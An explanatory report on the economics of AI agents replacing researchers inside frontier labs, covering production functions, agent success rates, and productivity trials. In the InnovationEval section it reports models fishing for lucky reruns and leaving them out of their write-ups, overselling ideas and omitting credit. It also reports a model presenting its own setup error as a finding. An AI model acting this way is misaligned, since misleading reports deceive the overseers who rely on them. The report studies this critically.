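# The economics of replacing human researchers with AI agents inside frontier AI labs

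## What goes into AI research, and what would it mean for agents to replace researchers?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Much of their work is research. People look for ways to train better models with a given amount of computing power, test them, and use the ones that work in the next big training run. In 2026 the labs began to hand a large part of this work to agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster.

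At OpenAI, agents' total running time in the research organization overtook total human working time around June 2026. By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This ratio compares only hours, so it does not mean that agents do the work of three extra researchers for each human one. An agent can spend eight hours on a task that a researcher would have finished in a morning or would not have done at all.

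A lab that wants to speed up its research can hire people, run more agents or buy more computing power for experiments. The economics of replacing researchers concerns how a lab chooses among these options and how much progress its choice produces.

### What a lab pays for

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses five inputs to AI research: human researchers, inference compute, research compute, training compute and data. Inference compute is the computing power it takes to run a trained model, and it is how the paper represents agents. Research compute, which the paper calls experimental compute, goes into experiments, including the ones that fail. Training compute and data go into the final run that produces the model customers will use.

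*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that people in this debate mostly use "compute" to mean training compute. They do so because of scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their training runs get bigger. Research compute matters more for the question of replacing researchers, because researchers use it to test their ideas.

Experiments may also account for most of the computing bill. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a very different figure for the same company and year, taken from a press report, of one dollar of research compute for every three dollars of training compute. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. The 90% covers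 every training run that did not directly shape a released model, so a large rehearsal for the final run counts as an experiment there but might well count as training elsewhere.

Figures for people are a little firmer. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that headcounts at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year in the years to 2025, and that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They found no public data on spending on agents. They quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to in-house coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but the statement does not include the share itself. Some of this data may become public, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the allocation of compute, along with AI's share of R&D work and the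 oversight of agents.

The same chips can run either experiments or agents. When a lab replaces a researcher with an agent, it uses compute in place of human labor, which leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### The six phases of the work

Judging which parts of a researcher's job an agent could take over requires a list of those parts. Economists who study automation usually use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. Its closest entry to a lab researcher includes tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly anything a programmer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work of a frontier lab more finely, into more than sixty tasks across six phases.

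Suppose a team suspects that its next model would be better at mathematics if the training data held more worked solutions.

- **Decide.** The team picks this idea over several others and claims chips for it.
- **Design.** Someone turns the hunch into an experiment: which model sizes to try, how many worked solutions to add, what result would count as success.
- **Build.** Engineers write the experiment code and assemble the dataset.
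- **Run.** The training runs start and somebody watches them, catches a fault as it emerges and gets the run healthy again. Keeping the hardware working and serving customers also belong here.
- **Analyze.** The scores went up, and the team has to find out whether the model improved or whether test questions had leaked into the training data.
- **Communicate.** A memo sets out the findings for the people who will decide whether to use the new data mix at full scale, and the cycle starts again.

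These phases take very different amounts of time. The eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes much longer. They regarded both as crucial. An agent that writes code well can therefore free up much of a researcher's week without helping to form hypotheses, which the whole loop depends on. OpenAI similarly says of its own research that a failure at any step can hold up the entire process, and that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

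### Helping a researcher and replacing one

Epoch AI's staff also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0 the AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a human leads the work and reviews everything. At 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

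An agent at any level from 1 to 4 is helping. A person is still part of the task, and that person's hours limit how often the lab can do it. The step from 4 to 5 may look small on the scale, but for the economics it is the big one, because at 5 the lab can do as much of the task as it has chips to run agents on. (The ratings are the subjective judgements of Epoch's own staff, as Epoch AI readily says. How often agents succeed at real tasks inside the labs is a separate matter.)

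Researchers do dozens of different tasks, so an agent that replaces a person at one task is still far from replacing a researcher. If agents took over all the coding, researchers would spend their time on their other tasks, and a lab might want more researchers because each would get more done. OpenAI makes a related distinction between a "research intern" and an automated researcher. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it announced in September 2026 that it had one. It aims to have the automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

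Cunningham and colleagues define AI R&D as automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A system that could do everything a researcher does, but at ten times the cost, would not meet this definition. A lab whose research is automatable might still employ people to do it, because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

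The definition does not require agents to do every task people do today. Some tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of the summary memo, which agents may not need if they can share their findings in other ways. AI systems may also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of tasks based on human work would then miss what matters.

Whitfill and Wu give the simplest model of full replacement. They assume that an AI is a perfect substitute for a human researcher, so total research labor is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies the lab can run. The number of copies is the available inference compute multiplied by the quality of the lab's algorithms, divided by the compute one copy needs. A lab with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 9,000 copies would have the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If better algorithms then doubled the number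 of copies those chips could run, it would have the equivalent of 19,000, without hiring anyone or buying anything.

Real agents are not copies of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying the quantity of inference compute by a quality factor that rises with the model's capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead models research as many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Better technology increases the research work done per unit of compute and shrinks the share of human-only tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. As long as some human-only tasks remain, adding more agent work on the others therefore has diminishing returns.

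### How far labor can stand in for compute

Even with 10,000 researchers, 9,000 of them AI agents, the lab has the same research compute as before. It might make ten times as much progress, twice as much, or no more than before, depending on how well extra thinking makes up for experiments it lacks the compute to run.

Economists analyze questions like this with a production function, a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. Here the output is research progress (Y), and the inputs are research labor (L) and research compute (K). The most important property is the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists can infer σ from how a lab responds to a change in relative prices. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and the lab raises its ratio of compute to labor by 5%, σ is about 0.5. If the lab raises the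 ratio by 20%, σ is about 2. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

The usual formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the values of α and ρ. The interesting cases are those where only one input grows.

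Three values of ρ give simpler formulas. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and output becomes the smaller of L and K. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, compares this case, known as fixed proportions, to left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^α × K^(1−α). At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, αL + (1−α)K. Labor and compute are perfect substitutes, like butter and margarine in Kwa's comparison, and a lab could in principle use only one of them.

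Suppose the lab above starts with labor and compute both at 1, so output is also 1, and α is 0.5. Labor then rises to 10 while compute stays at 1. Let ρ be −0.4, which makes labor and compute moderate complements. Ten to the power −0.4 is about 0.398, and the average of that and 1 is 0.699. Raising 0.699 to the power 1/ρ, which is −2.5, gives a new output of about 2.4.

| Case | ρ | σ | Output after a tenfold rise in labor |
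|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | −∞ | 0 | 1× |
| Moderate complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 3.2× |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | ∞ | 5.5× |

Adding the 9,000 artificial researchers doesn't raise output at all in the top row, but raises it more than fivefold in the bottom row. As labor keeps growing, output has no upper limit under Cobb-Douglas or anything more flexible. When the inputs are complements, output is capped, and at ρ = −0.4 even unlimited labor would raise it only about 5.7-fold.

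There are decent reasons to expect thinking and compute to be either substitutes or complements in AI research. Whitfill and Wu set out the case for substitutes, which is that more thinking lets a lab design its experiments more carefully, choose better which ones to run, and learn from small runs before running big ones. Skeptics reply that ideas eventually need a compute-intensive test, however good the thinking behind them. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution from labs' past spending fall above or below 1 depending on the specification, so they don't settle the question.

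The CES form assumes that the elasticity of substitution stays constant, which may not hold when labor increases tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues say the true function is not obvious, because it depends heavily on how humans and AI systems differ and on how valuable extra intelligence is in research.

Confusingly, σ can also describe other pairs of inputs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, uses it for the elasticity between AI and human workers. When σ is above 1, cheaper AI leads firms to replace workers with machines, and when it is below 1, cheaper AI makes an extra worker more valuable and raises the demand for people. Inside a lab, that elasticity would affect whether cheaper agents mean fewer researchers, while the elasticity between research labor and research compute affects whether a larger workforce, human or AI, speeds up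 research. Whitfill and Wu's thought experiment makes agents perfect substitutes for people but doesn't specify the elasticity between labor and compute, so agents could replace every researcher in a lab and progress could still stall for lack of compute.

### Three measures of speed-up

Claims about how much AI accelerates research conflate three quantities. Task speed-up is how much faster a task gets done with AI than without it. For example, finishing eight hours of debugging in one hour is an eightfold speed-up. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. R&D acceleration is the factor by which the lab's overall pace of progress has risen.

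An example from Kwa shows how a speed-up in coding translates into a researcher's overall uplift. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The example treats this as an eightfold speed-up in coding, and assumes that coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and that AI does nothing for the other half. If research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, a full day's work now takes half a day plus a sixteenth, and uplift is about 1.8-fold. Under Cobb-Douglas, uplift is 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.83-fold. It would reach the full eightfold only if code could substitute perfectly for reading, thinking and judging results.

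Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas estimate that eight times the code amounts to 2.83 times the research labor, then estimates how much faster the lab would progress. The lab's progress also depends on research compute, which agents do not increase. He borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, progress is multiplied by 2.83 to the power 0.55, or 1.77.

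The numbers deserve little weight. The exponents are a judgement call, Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and Anthropic, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The finding that the gain shrinks at each step is much more robust, since it depends only on researchers doing more than the task in question and labs needing more than researchers. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues more generally that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

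This order may not hold in practice, because labs keep adding compute. Kwa estimates that their compute grows about threefold a year, which under the same formula speeds up research about 1.6-fold without any help from agents. Multiplying that by the agents' 1.77-fold contribution gives a pace 2.9 times that of a year earlier, slightly more than the uplift of the lab's researchers. An outsider who saw only the faster pace and credited all of it to AI would overstate the agents' contribution by more than half.

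## Which research tasks can agents do inside the labs?

OpenAI's ratio of agent hours to human hours includes time agents spent on tasks they failed and on tasks they finished only after a person stepped in. Fortune (2026) took the ratio to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work, but how much research the lab got from those agent hours depends on which tasks agents can finish.

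Agents do best at short, well-defined tasks, and OpenAI's researchers now bring fewer of these to their colleagues. Many longer tasks still need human help. When Epoch AI tested agents on a complete research project, none matched the human result.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by how long a person would take to do them. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers a report OpenAI published in November. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

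Success rates vary more by kind of work than between these two lengths. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs trained models for users.

One plausible reason agents do better at monitoring training runs than at inference code is that mistakes are easier to spot in monitoring. An agent watching a training run has to notice when a stream of measurements goes wrong. Inference code has to give correct outputs quickly to many users at once, and some faults may appear only under heavy load. Agents' weakness at inference code matters economically because better code would let a lab run more agents on the same chips.

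Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the low figure as agents stumbling on "core software engineering", which is too broad because agents do well at other kinds of engineering. Staff at OpenAI say agents excel at troubleshooting the lab's research infrastructure, and OpenAI's September report contains some behavioral evidence for this. During 2026, attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic.

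This evidence is less precise than a success rate but in one way more convincing, because researchers with broken experiments would probably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' fixes hadn't worked.

### How OpenAI counts a success

The success rates come from what OpenAI's September report calls an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines other agents' work and judges how each task turned out. The September analysis counts only tasks where OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and it excludes uncertain results. It also drops any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task lengths are estimates too, since nobody timed a person doing the same work. The November figures are similar estimates, but they count only successes without human help.

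Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably makes agents look better than they are, because agents tend to be weaker at those tasks. When a researcher asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing, the classifier can judge success by whether the program runs afterwards. If the researcher instead asks which of two training methods is more promising, there may never be a clear answer, and the task isn't counted.

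Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They often do a task without an agent if they expect the agent to do it badly, and those tasks are left out of the statistics. So the 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks that people gave to agents, which may be quite different from the share of all such tasks that agents could do.

These choices change over time, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks shifted between March and October, so better models and better delegation could each explain part of the rise. For example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring runs and writing inference code, and agents succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If it grows to half, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents have not improved.

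The success rate could also understate the improvement in agents if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks. OpenAI says that researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ a lot in difficulty.

Which effect is larger is unclear. Researchers certainly delegate more work than before, with agents averaging 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, so the mix of tasks has probably changed too. Running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks would separate the two effects. Until someone does that with OpenAI's tasks, the doubling is good evidence that researchers get more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents have improved.

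### Where people still step in

OpenAI reported in September that humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. In March, agents finished 13% of such tasks unaided. If humans also intervened in more than half of that month's successes, agents finished more than 26% of the tasks with or without help.

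The count doesn't separate big interventions from small ones. A researcher might spend a minute correcting a file name or an afternoon explaining why the whole approach is wrong, and each would count as one intervention. The difference matters because a lab can run a hundred agents if each needs a minute of attention, but not if each needs an afternoon.

Anthropic's measure comes closer to the share of the whole job. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, roughly level 4 on Epoch AI's five-point scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The measure weights tasks by the human working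 time they take. It relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced, so the exact number warrants some caution.

Agents do much less of the work of deciding what to research. OpenAI measured its agents' output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and sorted it by the six phases in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August, all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the total.

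Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision to switch to another line of research might fit in a paragraph, while the code that follows might run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of tokens even if agents made every decision in the lab. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence that agents don't make all of those decisions.

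### A test of a whole research project

The labs' figures mostly describe tasks that researchers have taken from larger projects. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can do a whole project, from the first idea to a finished result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its early results.

The task was to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after a model's main training run in which developers improve its behavior and its skill at particular kinds of problem. The agents had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their improvement over that method with the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents did not have to rediscover SDPO. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60,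 for example, a new technique that scored 53.5 would have 35% of SDPO's gains.

Epoch ran the test on two models that had not been trained on the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, equivalent to running 125 GPUs for a day, which costs thousands of dollars. Neither had internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer.

Sol did slightly better than the existing method, apparently by copying older techniques it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its technique made training much slower, which matters to a lab with limited compute. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

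Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Training involves randomness, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean, even when the method brings no improvement. Owen and Bye found in the transcripts that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol left them out of its own.

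The write-ups also oversold the ideas. They described the new mechanisms at length, although these contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye don't decide whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whichever it was, a lab would need a person to check the work before relying on it.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They showed signs of having memorized its details, so they no longer had to come up with the idea, but they still scored below the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the evaluation with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when describing its method, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. It then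 presented a different change, which added little to its score, as its main innovation. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also scored below the original.

InnovationEval has so far used only one target technique, a published success. Research teams try many ideas that fail but mostly publish the ones that work. A human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and no hints might also have fallen well short of SDPO, so the 15% doesn't mean that an agent is worth 15% of a researcher. This objection applies much less to the later runs, where the models already knew of a technique that worked.

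### Ordinary work at Epoch

Inventing a training technique is among the hardest things a researcher does. Epoch AI has also tested models on more routine work that its staff do, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Graders use a rubric based on what Epoch would expect of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

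*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier items on each rubric and missed the harder ones, so the score does not mean that Epoch could automate 65% of the work.

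The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. One task was to make a graphic in Epoch's house style, with plenty of earlier graphics as a guide. Fable 5.1 put so much information into its chart that the point was hard to find, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A lab choosing between them on benchmark scores alone would have missed a large difference in how much usable work they produce.

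The test's design makes it more likely that every model will fail. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch removes each task once models can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The scores are still informative, but the finding that no model met the standard is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems. Epoch also doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks resemble the analysis and communication in a lab's work more than the building and running.

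### Ideas, execution or judgement

A research project can fail because the idea is poor, because the execution is poor, or because nobody notices that the results are misleading. What a lab would still need people for depends on which of these problems holds agents back. If agents lacked only good ideas, a few researchers could supply ideas to many agents. If agents can't judge results, people have to check everything the agents produce, so human work grows with the number of agents.

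Some evidence suggests that agents have few good ideas. Sol's best result in InnovationEval came from older methods. People OpenAI interviewed about how it developed its recent models credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the main training run. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. Epoch's staff found that models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

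Owen and Bye conclude from the later InnovationEval runs that execution is also a bottleneck, since models that knew about SDPO still couldn't match it. That seems right, but Fable 5.1's attempt could also be a failure of judgement. After its first experiments came out badly, it dropped a method that human researchers had shown to work. An experienced researcher would suspect a bug. Deciding whether the idea or the code caused a bad result is part of judging results, and in practice it is hard to separate from execution.

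In a pilot experiment in Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment was easy enough to repair, but the misinterpretation was a bigger problem because a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

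*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports similar weaknesses in METR's tests of publicly available models. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models tended to settle for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

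Across this evidence, judgement appears to be the most widespread weakness, with execution close behind. The inflated scores in InnovationEval are a different problem. The models recognized what the reruns would do and judged the results correctly, but then reported them misleadingly. Better judgement wouldn't fix that, and it might make misleading reports harder to catch.

The way developers train models may explain part of the pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America notes, because success is hard to define and may take a long time to confirm.

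### How quickly the failures are shrinking

All of these results describe models that developers replace every few months. In METR's original tests, the length of the tasks that frontier models could complete, measured by how long people took, doubled every four months. At that rate, models would go from handling one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year. In its November update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while judgement lagged behind coding.

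Agents are also improving at less tidy work. The best models scored 65% in one Epoch test, and only a few weeks later Fable 5.2 scored 82% in another, although changes to the tasks could account for part of the difference. Owen and Bye describe the failures in InnovationEval but also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

People who expect labs to automate research soon can reasonably argue that the trend matters more than the failures seen in 2026. The main counterargument is that the steepest trends come from tasks a computer can check, and nobody has shown that progress on other tasks is as fast. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said that understanding them would take much more work. Epoch's results give some support to both sides, because models do worst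 on its open-ended tasks but their average scores are rising.

A steady rise in scores could suddenly change who does the work. When a model meets 65% or 82% of Epoch's standard, a person still has to find and fix the faults in its output, and the higher score mainly means fewer corrections. Once a model reliably meets the whole standard, as Fable 5.1 nearly did for basic charts, the lab can stop assigning anyone to the task.

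## How much do coding agents speed up software work?

Success rates don't show how much time agents save, because that also depends on how long people spend checking the work. An agent that fails at half its tasks can still save time if people spot the failures quickly. But if checking takes longer than doing the job by hand, using an agent can waste time even when it usually succeeds. Measuring the time saved requires comparing work done with AI to similar work done without it. Most such comparisons come from outside the labs, from open-source projects and companies that write ordinary software.

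The best company studies for early 2026 suggest that AI tools raised the amount of finished code by roughly a quarter to a half. People who use agents tend to report much larger gains, partly because they misjudge how long the work takes and partly because agents change which work they do.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to continue their normal work on open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

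Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, a developer with AI could not look more productive by splitting one job into three. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

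Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where the AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new or unfamiliar code, or to better models. The models in the trial are now long out of date.

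The gap between perceived and measured speed-up is the more lasting finding, although developers don't always overestimate. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers did a short standard task 56% faster but estimated the gain at only about 35%. Self-reports seem to be unreliable in general, and because they can be too high or too low, dividing them all by a fixed factor wouldn't correct them.

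### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data a very weak guide to the true speed-up.

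The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from the tools. 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Both kinds of selection make the measured speed-up too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to 108 minutes and the other three to 12 minutes. AI saves 34% of the time across all ten tasks. If the developer keeps the last three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

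Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with large open-ended projects that were hard to package. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic even for early 2025.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers are less likely to accept the lower rate for a day of tedious work that an agent could do, so the cut probably strengthened the selection and lowered the estimate further. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the bigger cause. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the longest ones, the measured average time without AI was too short, so the estimate again understated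 the speed-up.

Task times were also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. If a developer does a second task while an agent works on the first, it is unclear how long the first task took. Counting the whole wait makes AI look too slow, while counting only the minutes spent on prompts makes it look too fast. For some developers, the quality of the finished work also differed between the two conditions. Both problems could bias the result in either direction.

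The biases mostly make the estimated speed-up too small, and METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. The estimates can't show how much larger the true speed-up was.

### Estimates from transcripts

As trials became harder to run, METR tried an easier method, also published in February 2026. It collected 5,305 transcripts from January of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used a language model to estimate, from condensed versions of the transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that worked. METR then divided that estimate by the time each person actively spent with the agent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message.

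The seven people's time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain part of the difference, but the sample is too small to show this.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the overall productivity gain. When it compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates, the two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and the model's were usually higher. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets an overall speed-up of 2.5, because the same eight-hour day of work would have taken 20 hours without Claude Code.

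Even that would overstate the speedup if the researcher would never have done some of the coding by hand. In one staff member's sample of eight pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), about three and a half were work the person wouldn't have done without AI.

### Why speed overstates value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

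The gap comes from tasks people do only because agents make them quick. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work and the other four building a website with an agent. Building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, which makes the academic 3.9 times as fast. But the academic wouldn't have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth no more than what they used to do in those four hours, the value of the week's work hasn't risen.

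Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, put this into a simple model. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours a task takes before and after AI arrives, and x₀ and x₁ the number of times a person does it before and after. Adding up over all kinds of task gives two measures of speed:

Speed-up on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

Speed-up on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁

Measuring the speedup on the old tasks, the ones people did before AI, misses the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI has made faster. The new tasks include the website, so measuring the speedup on them counts hours that nobody would have spent without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the gain in value lies between the two measures if people divide their time to get the most value and doing twice as much of every task doubles the total value. Economists use the same kind of result for price indexes, where the true change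 in the cost of living lies between the figures for an old and a new shopping basket.

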